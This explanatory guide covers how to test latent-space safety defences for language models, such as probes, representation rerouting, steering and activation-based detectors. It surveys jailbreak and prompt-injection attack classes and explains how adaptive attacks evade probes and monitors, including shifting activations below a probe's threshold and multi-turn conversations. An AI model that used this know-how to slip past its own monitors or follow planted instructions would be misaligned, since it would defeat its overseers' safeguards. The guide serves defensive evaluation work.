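# How to test whether a latent-space defence for language models works

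## Latent-space defences and the attacks they are meant to stop

A latent-space defence is a safeguard that reads or changes the numbers a language model computes internally, whereas an ordinary filter checks only the model's input and output text. Developers use these defences to stop people from misusing a model, for instance to get help with a cyberattack, and to stop outsiders from hijacking an AI assistant that is working for someone else. Developers also train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts and techniques that get a model to comply anyway.

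Some latent-space defences are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to latent-space detectors in the public versions of Google's Gemini model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built similar detectors into a larger safeguard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and ran it alongside real traffic. Many other latent-space defences exist only as research proposals.

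### Activations and latent space

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's list to take account of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The lists that the layers produce are the model's activations, which papers also call representations or hidden states. The open model Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and a single activation in a model like this contains thousands of numbers.

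An activation is a list of several thousand numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these fix a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, called the latent space. Ordinary geometry still works there, so one can measure the distance between two activations or move from a point in a given direction. Some directions correspond to things people care about. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that in 13 chat models a single direction governs whether the model refuses. Researchers find this direction by taking the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

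### What a probe computes

The simplest device that exploits this geometry is a linear probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations from requests they have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a fixed offset. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that training had settled on the weights (1, −0.5) and the offset −0.4. A request with the activation (0.9, 0.2) then scores

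(1 × 0.9) + (−0.5 × 0.2) − 0.4 = 0.4

which is above zero, so the probe flags the request. A request at (0.4, 0.2) scores −0.1 and passes. The points that score exactly zero form a straight line across the map, and the probe's verdict depends only on which side of the line an activation falls.

In practice, developers convert the score into a probability (0.4 becomes about 0.6, and zero becomes 0.5) and choose the threshold at which the probe flags a request. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the probe flags.

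A real request has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. The choice of rule can determine whether a request is flagged. If the token in the example sits among nine harmless ones that score −0.3 each, the average is −0.23 and the request passes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and one of their remedies is a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them. Cunningham and colleagues worried instead that one token with an extremely high score would cause a whole conversation to be flagged, so they average over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens during training.

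### Three places to intervene

A probe only reads activations. Other defences retrain the model to produce different activations, or edit the activations while the model runs.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known retraining method, representation rerouting, under the name "circuit breakers". The method fine-tunes a model on harmful answers and ordinary conversations. It pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original direction while keeping those on ordinary conversations close to their original values. A model that starts on a harmful answer should then switch to a refusal or produce gibberish.

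Latent adversarial training pursues the same goal by a different method. During training, an artificial adversary disturbs the model's activations to make a harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely, and the model is then adjusted to give the harmless answer anyway. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses for comparison, the adversary disturbs the embeddings and three of the layers. Before each round of adjustment to the model, it has 16 rounds to search for the most damaging disturbance below a fixed size.

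Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, estimate which part of an activation carries the signal to refuse, subtract it from the activations of harmful requests, and train the model to refuse without it. This replaces the search for an adversarial perturbation. Training of this kind tends to produce over-refusal, in which the model turns away harmless requests that look harmful, so they add a correction at run time that shifts such requests back towards the harmless region. Their defence therefore belongs partly with the editing methods below. The most recent proposal, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), criticises the adversary in earlier versions for provoking too narrow a range of bad behaviour. Its own adversary is meant to provoke a wider range without a harmful answer being specified in advance.

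Detectors read a model's activations without changing the model. They are attractive mainly because they add little computation. Checking every request with a second language model can double the computation required, whereas a probe uses activations the first model has already produced. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes this argument for probes that watch for harmful content and prompt injection while the model generates its reply. A system doesn't have to refuse every request that a probe flags. Kramár and colleagues trust the probe when its score is very high or very low and pass uncertain cases to a language model, which in their tests had to check fewer than one request in ten. Anyone testing such a system has to decide whether to test the probe alone or the probe and language model together.

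JBShield, which Derya and Sunar examine, detects jailbreaks by looking for two concepts in the activations rather than by using a probe. Each concept is represented by a direction. One direction separates harmful from harmless requests, and the other separates jailbreaks from the same harmful requests without the jailbreak. JBShield raises an alarm only when both concepts are strongly present. The jailbreak direction is specific to one family of attacks, so the defender has to know in advance which family to expect, as Derya and Sunar point out.

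Derya and Sunar's own replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, is a distance-based outlier detector. It records how closely a request's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, giving a profile of 15 numbers. It then measures how far this profile lies from those of known harmless and harmful requests, using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a departure more weight where ordinary requests vary less. Derya and Sunar calibrate the detector without jailbreak examples, expecting a jailbreak's profile to be unlike those of either group.

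Steering edits activations while the model runs. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play hundreds of characters, averaged the activations, and took the direction from those characters to the model's normal assistant manner. Some jailbreaks work by getting the model to play a role, which moves its activations away from the assistant end of this direction. The paper's remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum value along the direction. If the minimum is 0.5, the method adds 0.3 in the assistant direction to an activation at 0.2 and leaves one at 0.7 unchanged. Applied to 8 of the 64 layers in one model and 16 of the 80 in another, capping cut harmful responses to a collection of role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering to defend against prompt injection.

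Who can switch off a defence depends on whether it is built into the model's weights (its learned parameters). Detectors and steering are added around the model, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. Retraining changes the weights themselves, so its protection comes with the download, but it can be undone. The US standards agency NIST (2025) includes further fine-tuning that removes refusals and other safeguards inside the model in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

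### What the attacker can see

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, can observe the activations, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter any number inside the model or at its output. With black-box access and output scores, the attacker can send any input and receives both the reply and the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. With text-only black-box access, the attacker sees only the reply. An ordinary user of a chat website has text-only access, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it.

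Access to the model is separate from knowledge of the defence. An attacker who sees only text may still know that a probe is running, perhaps because the company published a paper about it. Nasr and colleagues follow an old convention in computer security and assume that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. A threat model records what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have.

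A defence may claim to block some or all of the following attack classes.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks plainly for the harmful thing | Text only |
| Optimised suffix | Has an algorithm search for a string of tokens to append to the request | White-box for gradient methods; text only if the string comes from an attack on another model |
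| Automated rewriting | Has a second language model reword the request repeatedly, guided by how the target responds | Text only |
| Multi-turn human persuasion | Talks the model round over several messages | Text only |
| Prefilled answer | Writes the opening of the model's own reply, which the model then continues | A service that offers this feature, or the weights |
| Change to input embeddings | Alters the numbers that stand for the input, bypassing words altogether | White-box |
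| Prompt injection | Plants instructions in material the model will read | Control of a web page, document or message; no access to the model itself |

A direct request is hardly an attack, but a test needs it, since it shows what the model does before anybody makes an effort.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard method for optimising suffixes, needs access to a model's gradients. Nasr and colleagues report that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a 20-token suffix. Models with hidden weights can still be attacked, because suffixes found on an open model sometimes work on a closed one.

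Automated rewriting and human persuasion need only the access every customer has. In automated rewriting, one model proposes wordings, the target answers, and a judge scores the answers to guide the next wording. NIST notes that this requires no human effort once it is running. People are slower and more expensive, but Nasr and colleagues still rate them the most effective attackers, and recruited more than 500 for a competition. Cunningham and colleagues report over 1,700 hours of human attacks on their system. The two classes overlap, since a multi-turn method that began as manual work now has a fully automated version.

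Attackers can prefill a hosted model's answers only if the provider allows it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of developer documentation, presents prefilling as a convenient way to get answers in a fixed format. By June 2026, a user's forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, had quoted an error message rejecting prefilled answers for that model. Removing the feature blocks this attack on the hosted service, but anyone who has the weights of an open model can still prefill its answers.

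Embedding attacks produce inputs that may correspond to no possible text. Zou and colleagues included one in their tests and called it an unrealistically strong threat model. That description is fair for a hosted chatbot but seems less so for an open-weight model. In either case, the attack is a useful stress test of a defence meant to act on the model's internals regardless of the input.

Prompt injection differs from the other classes of attack because it targets the user, rather than the developer's rules as a jailbreak does. The user's assistant reads a web page containing planted instructions, then forwards private files or sends an email. This is possible because models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The planted instruction may be as innocuous as a request to send an email, so a detector that has learned to recognise harmful requests may miss it. Success against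 jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop injections.

### Attack success, and what a failed attack means

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of behaviours for which the attack obtained a response judged harmful within a stated number of attempts. A behaviour is one harmful request from a test set, and the judge may be a person, a rule or another model. The definition includes the number of attempts because it can greatly change the result. *CounterSteer* reports an experiment with 18 test cases and 24 variants of an injection. About 30% of single attempts got through the defence, but at least one variant got through in 13 of the 18 cases (72%).

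A static attack is a fixed prompt or method that the tester applies without regard to the defence. Lu and colleagues' role-play jailbreaks are static because the 1,100 combinations of role and question are a sample from a dataset that other researchers made before activation capping existed. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the defence under test. Against a probe, for example, the attacker would look for an input that draws out the harmful answer while keeping the probe's score below the threshold. An attacker can also adapt without white-box access, by noticing which attempts get blocked and trying something different.

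Static tests are popular because they take few resources and are easy to repeat. They measure how well a defence works against attackers who do not know about it. NIST warns that evaluations may miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes Google deployed, say their techniques do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

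A badly run adaptive test can also mislead. A low ASR may mean that the defence is strong, or that the attack was weak because its search stopped too early, optimised for the wrong goal or contained a bug. Zou and colleagues' embedding attack succeeded on 9.6% of behaviours against one of their retrained models and 15.7% against the other. Derya and Sunar report that Schwinn and Geisler made three modifications to that attack and reached 100% on both.

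## Turning an analogy into a claim that can be tested

Zou and colleagues call their method "circuit breakers". A household circuit breaker cuts the power when too much current flows, whichever appliance is at fault. They designed their method to cut off a harmful answer in the same way, whichever jailbreak prompted it, which gave them a reason to expect their retrained models to withstand attacks that nobody had tried yet. The analogy doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed, but a tester can restate it as a set of premises and look for an observation that would refute each one.

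### How representation rerouting works

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, written by a language model without safety training. Zou and colleagues discarded any example whose wording was too similar to a request in HarmBench, the public benchmark they later used for testing. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before. It includes ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look harmful and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals.

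The training is supposed to disrupt harmful answers, but if a model already refuses well, a harmful request leads it towards a refusal instead. The solution was to delete the request and keep the answer, so that the model processes harmful text without a request that would trigger a refusal.

At each training step, two copies of the model process the same text. One copy is frozen and the other is in training. The method compares their activations at layers 10 and 20 and computes two losses, which are numbers that training tries to make small. For harmful text the loss is

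rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the original and new activations)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose again that activations had only two numbers and that the original activation was (1, 0). A new activation at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the loss is 0.8. At (0, 1) the loss is zero. At (−0.6, 0.8) the similarity is −0.6, but the cut-off keeps the loss at zero, so pushing an activation beyond a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing activations towards random directions, but some versions failed to train and another gave less protection on Llama 3.

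For harmless text, the loss is the straight-line distance between the original and new activations. A move from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) gives a loss of about 0.63. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure also penalises a change in length.

A schedule sets the balance between the two:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weights on the two losses therefore start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and finish at 5 each. Training mostly disrupts the harmful text at first, then gives growing weight to keeping ordinary conversation intact. It took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

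Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead of the harmful answer. More importantly for the argument that follows, neither refers to an attack.

### Four premises behind "attack-agnostic"

Developers have long trained models on examples of attacks, but these models often fail against other kinds of attack. Zou and colleagues argue that their method avoids this problem because the activations behind a harmful output are "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". A defender would then need to cover only a well-defined set of harmful outputs, rather than anticipate every input. They add that an attacker has to keep control through all the steps in which a model writes its answer, so the defence has a chance to interrupt the attack at each one.

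A circuit breaker protects a wire from any appliance because the current that trips the breaker is the same current that overheats the wire. Harmful text has no such guaranteed link to particular activations. For the defence to work as the analogy suggests, harmful answers must share activations whatever attack elicits them, the training set must cover those activations, the retrained model must have no other way of producing the same answers, and the interruption must come before the attacker has anything useful.

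**Harmful answers share activations.** Evidence that an identical harmful answer had clearly different activations depending on the text before it would count against this premise. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) observed this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They took five successful multi-turn jailbreaks of the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how much of the conversation came before it. A probe trained on harmful and harmless single-turn text then classified each token of the answer. The probe classified far more tokens as harmful when the answer followed a plain request for the same thing than when it followed the full conversation. By the end of the conversation, the answer's activations were closer to those of harmless text.

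Five conversations are a small sample, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have detected a difference other than harmfulness. They also automated the attack, allowing up to ten turns per attempt. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the circuit-breaker model and 64.2% against the original. These percentages are rough because the automated judge did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

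Zou and colleagues limit their conclusion to single-turn conversations, so a successful multi-turn attack does not contradict it. But such an attack does count against their reasoning, since the number of turns shouldn't matter if the activations are independent of the attack.

**The training set covers them.** If this is false, attacks should succeed much more often on kinds of harm that the training set leaves out. Zou and colleagues tested this by sorting their training data into six categories of harm, training a separate model on each, and testing every model on every category. The Llama 3 models did well on their own categories. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to the others better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Protection depended largely on how closely the test resembled the training text, although Mistral, the other model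 they tested, did better on unfamiliar categories.

Poor coverage is also a more charitable explanation of the multi-turn result. The training set may lack harmful activations from long conversations, which a defender could add. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend defences that cover multi-turn activations as well. But a method that needs examples of each form of attack is no longer attack-agnostic.

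**No other activations produce the same answer.** The losses do not ensure this. The rerouting loss changes the model's activations on the training text, but it does not penalise the model for producing the same words from other activations. A single confirmed case of the retrained model giving a complete harmful answer from activations that resemble those of harmless text would refute the premise, and the five conversations appear to be such cases. A search that finds no such case can never be equally strong evidence for the premise, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

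**The interruption comes in time.** Usable harmful content before the refusal or the gibberish would count against this claim. Zou and colleagues traced activations while models processed the planted opening of a harmful answer. In most of their examples, the activations changed during the opening, before the model had written anything of its own. In one, they changed only after the model had begun to write. Zou and colleagues call this a common scenario under attack and say the text becomes meaningless before it reveals harmful knowledge. A handful of traces can't establish how often that holds. A tester could count how many interrupted replies already contain something useful, and should be stricter with an AI agent, because one short command may do all the damage.

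### Immune systems, vaccines and shields

*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models its defence on the immune system, comparing a jailbreak to a pathogen and the defence's response to the production of antibodies. The defence appends an extra token to the model's reply, and a classifier uses the activation at that token to detect whether a jailbreak has succeeded. If it has, the system pairs the request with a refusal and fine-tunes the model's later layers on the pair while the model is in service.

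The comparison with immunity leads to three predictions. Immunity should survive an encounter with a different disease. It should protect against close relatives of the original pathogen much more than against others. Pathogens should also evolve to escape it.

Yu and colleagues tested the prediction about memory by exposing a model to 500 examples of one image-based attack, then 500 of another, then 500 of the first again. The attacks succeeded 1.4%, 6.6% and 0% of the time, so the model had kept its defence against the first attack. They tested specificity by training the model on one attack, freezing it, and trying the other. Training on the more complex attack reduced the success rate of the simpler one from 100% to 0%. Training on the simpler attack reduced the success rate of the more complex one only from 99.8% to 84.3%.

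That last figure fits the biology well, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's subtitle, which calls the defence "universal". Yu and colleagues reply that the system will adapt to new attacks. It can do so only if the classifier detects them, and only after some early attempts have succeeded. For one of the attacks, the system needed fewer than ten successful attempts to adapt, which may be tolerable for rude jokes but not for weapons. Yu and colleagues didn't test the equivalent of a pathogen evolving, because they tuned no attack to escape the classifier.

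In *Agent-Native Immune System*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose a layered defence for AI agents in which steering directions and small changes to a model's weights serve as "vaccines". They state that these vaccines resist prompt-based attacks because they alter the model's internal representations, but they cite no measurement of this resistance and argue for it only from the mechanism. They list their contributions as an architecture, a taxonomy, a framework and a theoretical distinction, and include new evaluation measures among the open problems. The analogy with real vaccines suggests a more precise prediction, that protection will be strongest against the attack a vaccine was made for and will weaken as new variants become less like it.

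The word "shield" predicts less, only that the defence stands in the way of whatever arrives. Still, *JBShield* (2025), which presents a concept-based detector, includes the sort of test that is missing from the immune-system work. It describes three kinds of attack tuned against the defence, with 50 jailbreak prompts for each model, and reports that the defence withstood them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, classify JBShield among the defences that adaptive attacks defeat. They have an interest in saying so because they propose a rival detector, but the disagreement is about a measurement that others can repeat.

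Analogies are useful for suggesting what to build and what to measure. Shen and colleagues trace the immune comparison back to Forrest and colleagues, who used it to develop negative-selection algorithms for detecting network intrusions. These algorithms generate many candidate detectors, discard any that react to normal traffic and keep the rest, much as the body removes immune cells that would attack its own tissue. The comparison therefore led to a procedure that anyone could run on real traffic. Similarly, calling a defence a "vaccine" suggests testing for cross-immunity, as Yu and colleagues did, and it is hard to think of a better first experiment.

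### Why a pattern in the activations isn't enough

The case for a latent-space defence may rest on an analogy, on measurements of activations, or on measurements of the model's behaviour under attack. Measurements of activations are easy to mistake for evidence about behaviour. They may show that harmful and harmless text occupy different regions of latent space, or that training moved the activations as intended, but they do not measure how often attacks succeed.

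*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) starts from the finding that a flat boundary can separate different kinds of text in latent space, and proposes a detector that uses it. In a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, refusal rates rose for harmful requests and prompt injections. This is evidence about behaviour, but the experiment used existing datasets and did not include an attacker trying to get past the detector. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that text filters are brittle when an attacker rewords a request, so it also looks for signals in the model's layers that identify jailbreaks.

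The study of multi-turn jailbreaks found that harmful and harmless single-turn text separated so cleanly in the circuit-breaker model that a probe classified 99.9% of the test tokens correctly. Yet more than half of the automated multi-turn attacks on the same model succeeded. Both results can hold because the probe was tested on text that researchers had collected, and attackers can write other kinds of text.

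A separation between harmful and harmless examples may also have nothing to do with how the model produces its answer. The examples can differ in topic, length or wording, and a probe will use any of these differences that help separate them. Scatter plots can mislead too, because they usually compress thousands of dimensions into two. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' plot of the original Llama model, those two dimensions accounted for only 6.7% of the variation.

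A defence can improve a model's behaviour even when it detects jailbreaks poorly. On Llama 3, Yu and colleagues' classifier caught only 40% of the jailbreaks made with one text-based method, but retraining the model on those was enough to cut the attack's overall success rate from 94.3% to 1%. Anyone who had measured only the classifier's detection rate would have rejected a defence that worked against that attack.

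Deliberately changing activations can also have unexpected effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) audited a method that works rather like a vaccine, although the paper does not make that comparison. The method adds the direction for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the weights less towards the trait. Developers then remove the direction before using the model. With the direction for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 72.3% to 4.4% on one model and from 61.0% to 22.0% on another. Hallucination itself stayed at 70% or above on all three models tested.

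Three safety benchmarks gave conflicting results for the direction for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. On the largest model, the HarmBench score started and ended at 48%, a second score improved from 67% to 61%, and compliance with unsafe requests on a third benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores hardly changed in any of these experiments. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and used no adaptive attacks. They also suspect that much of the improvement with the hallucination direction came from reversing damage caused by the fine-tuning data. Even so, neither the size of the change to the activations nor how well it suppressed the trait would have predicted the effect on attack success.

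### Do thousands of dimensions make evasion hard?

Each activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers. The size of this space may not protect the defender, because an attacker may not have to control all of the numbers at once to look harmless.

For a linear probe, the reverse is nearer the truth. The probe reduces an activation to one score, and the shortest distance from an activation to the probe's boundary is

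distance = |score| ÷ length of the list of weights

The example in the previous section had the weights (1, −0.5) and a harmful request with a score of 0.4. The length of the weights is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, so the request lies 0.4 / 1.12, or about 0.36, from the boundary. The same formula works in 4,096 dimensions, where 4,095 independent directions leave the score unchanged. Small changes add up across that many dimensions. If every weight were 1 or −1, shifting each of the 4,096 numbers by only 0.0001 in the right direction would lower the score by 0.41, enough to get this request through.

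This calculation underestimates the defence in one respect, because most attackers can choose only the words, not the activations they produce. Attackers must also remove the warning sign while keeping the harmful answer, and these two aims may conflict. Having many dimensions helps a defence only to the extent that it checks many of them and the harmful answer depends on the ones it checks.

Zhang and colleagues follow a prompt through all the layers partly for this reason, and they describe the resulting signal as hard to optimise against. That would be an advantage, but prompts that evade the defence may exist even if they are hard to find. Their own tests of an earlier detector, HiddenDetect, count against the argument from dimensions. An attack tuned against that detector got harmful answers from Llama 2 for 81% of requests, and they calculate that it both succeeded and escaped detection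 for 78% of requests. An attacker also does not need to calculate anything in latent space, since the multi-turn conversations moved the activations towards the harmless region through text alone. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that attacks could evade both probes and outlier detectors, although some probe designs were harder to evade and evasion reduced the model's performance on a complex task.

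### Writing the claim down

A claim is ready for testing when someone who doubts it knows what to measure. The following form is usually enough:

*This defence, on this model, holds this class of attack, by an attacker with this access and budget, to at most this success rate on these behaviours, at no more than this cost to harmless use.*

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, is a good example because its name and argument borrow from physics. They treat the model as a system in motion. At each layer, the detector ranks a prompt's nearest neighbours in a fixed collection of harmless prompts, and it flags prompts whose rankings change in an unusual way from layer to layer. They say a jailbreak starts out among harmful requests and drifts towards harmless ones. Their headline claim is "strong robustness", which becomes narrower when written in the form.

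| Part of the claim | Entry for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics |
|---|---|
| Defence | The detector on the open model Vicuna 7B, with its threshold fixed beforehand |
| Attack class | Optimised suffixes, tuned against the detector |
| Access | White-box, including full knowledge of the detector |
| Budget | 500 steps of 512 queries for each request |
| Behaviours | Harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection |
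| Maximum ASR | 15%, counting only harmful answers that escape detection |
| Cost to harmless use | Flags at most 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words |

The budget entry is the standard one for GCG, the suffix attack that Zhang and colleagues base their adaptive attack on, and a sceptical tester might set it higher. The maximum ASR comes from their report that the detector caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. At most 15% can therefore have succeeded, and fewer if some of the undetected attacks failed to get a harmful answer.

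Zhang and colleagues estimate the share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection by multiplying the two rates, but the product is exact only when the two are independent. Suppose 90 attacks in 100 get a harmful answer and 15 in 100 escape detection. The product is 13.5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. A tester should instead count the attacks that do both.

The 5% and 2% that Zhang and colleagues quote for harmless use are for Llama 2, not Vicuna. A threshold that gives those rates on one model may not give them on another, so the test has to measure detection and false positives together on Vicuna. If an attack within the budget gets harmful answers past the detector on a quarter of the requests, the claim is false, even if the trajectories look distinctive.

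## Baseline defences and the cost to ordinary users

A 15% attack success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. The defence helps a lot if the same attacks succeed 90% of the time on the undefended model, but it adds almost nothing if they succeed 16% of the time, or if a one-line instruction to refuse also lowers the rate to 15%. A low rate is also worth little if the defence achieves it by refusing harmless requests, such as nurses' questions about overdoses. A tester therefore has to run simpler alternatives against the same attacks and measure how much the defence and each alternative worsen responses to harmless requests.

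### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out, if the new defence does better |
|---|---|
| The same model with no defence | The model would have refused anyway |
| A safety prompt, which tells the model to refuse harmful requests | A few words of instruction would do as well |
| A text classifier that checks requests and replies | The activations add nothing to the words |
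| Adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples of attacks | Any training against attacks would do as well |
| A plain linear probe or distance-based detector | Reading activations helps, but the new design doesn't |
| The same training with the latent part removed or randomised | The benefit comes from the data or the extra training |

A defence doesn't have to do better in all six comparisons to be useful. A probe that only matches a text classifier may still be worth having because it uses less compute. But skipping a comparison leaves open the explanation it would have tested.

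An attack's success rate on the undefended model shows how much room a defence had to improve on it. Zou and colleagues report that representation rerouting cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, to zero on both of their models. The rate had been 93.4% on Mistral 7B but only 3.7% on Llama 3 8B, so the Llama result is weak evidence that the defence works. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded less often on the original Llama 3 than plain requests did (8.3% against 12.4%), so blocking them is also weak evidence.

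A detector's recall (the share of harmful requests it catches) should be reported separately for the requests that the undefended model answers, because catching a request that the model would refuse anyway adds no protection. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) sent 647 harmful requests to the open model Gemma 4 31B, eight times each, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Karne set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the hardest of three versions of the test, the model answered 340 requests. A linear probe caught 67% of the requests that the model refused, but only 21% of those it answered. Four text classifiers had the same weakness to varying degrees, and the best of them caught 55% of the answered requests.

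Safety prompts are the easiest alternative to implement, but Zou and colleagues tested one only on a model that also accepts images and left them out of their main comparison. Rerouting cut that model's compliance under attack by 84% relative to the original and by 85% relative to the version with the safety prompt, which implies that the prompt alone gave no protection. A safety prompt might have done better in the text experiments, at least against plain requests, which the undefended Mistral model answered 57.8% of the time.

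The best evidence that activations add useful information beyond the text comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared a probe with two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through, beating the smaller classifier and almost matching the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's were. They chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, although equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and larger classifier.

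A much cruder text baseline is also worth running. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector based on little more than word frequencies. It flagged none of the harmless cases in one test pool when its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks. If word frequencies can solve a test, success on that test can't show that a defence needs activations.

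Simple detectors that read activations are also hard to beat. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same text as their rerouted models and set the probes' thresholds so that they refused about as many harmless WildChat requests as those models did. A retrained model has no threshold to adjust, so a detector should be matched to it in this way before the two are compared. Across five kinds of attack, the average attack success rate on Mistral was 80.6% with no defence, 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a small neural network as the probe and 11.2% with rerouting. On Llama 3 the figures were 32.6%, 9.0%, 6.8% and 3.1%. The linear probe achieved about 89% of rerouting's improvement on Mistral and 80% on Llama 3. The comparison favours the probes, because the attacker didn't know about them and didn't try to evade them.

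A distance-based detector can be just as simple. One in Karne's test checks whether an activation is closer to the average for 100 harmful requests or for 100 harmless ones. It caught 24% of the requests that the model answered, slightly more than the linear probe did. More elaborate designs are sometimes worth the added complexity. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe averaging over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs, while the probe they selected missed 3%.

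The last comparison in the table isolates the effect of a defence's latent part. For a retraining method, the control model gets the same harmful and harmless text and the same number of training steps, but its loss depends only on the words it produces. For latent adversarial training, random disturbances of the same size can replace the adversary's. Zou and colleagues' experiments with random target directions compared ways of moving activations, so they can't show whether ordinary training on the same text would have worked as well.

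The natural control for steering is a random direction. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that changes a model's behaviour by rotating its activations within a plane defined by two directions. Replacing one of the two with a random direction made steering noticeably worse on most models, but Qwen2.5 7B remained easy to steer, so the choice of that direction can't have mattered much for that model.

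Some detectors compare each request with a fixed collection of examples. The control for these is to run the same detector with a different collection of the same size. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) did this for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, the detector in the sample claim above, by replacing some of its harmful examples, refitting it and resetting the threshold. Examples that improved detection of one attack class could reduce detection of others. A tester comparing two such detectors should therefore give both the same examples, or some of the difference in their results may come from the examples.

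### The 2024 rerouting results

The main results of Zou and colleagues (2024) are now mostly of historical interest, because later attacks did far better against rerouting. The results still show what can go wrong with a baseline. The figures are attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent.

| Attack | Mistral: refusal training | Mistral: adversarial training | Mistral: rerouting | Llama 3: refusal training | Llama 3: rerouting |
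|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN (evolved jailbreaks) | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer (rewriting, reused from another model) | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
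| Multilingual | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Change to input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Change to internal activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| **Average** | **76.7** | **31.7** | **9.8** | **38.1** | **3.8** |

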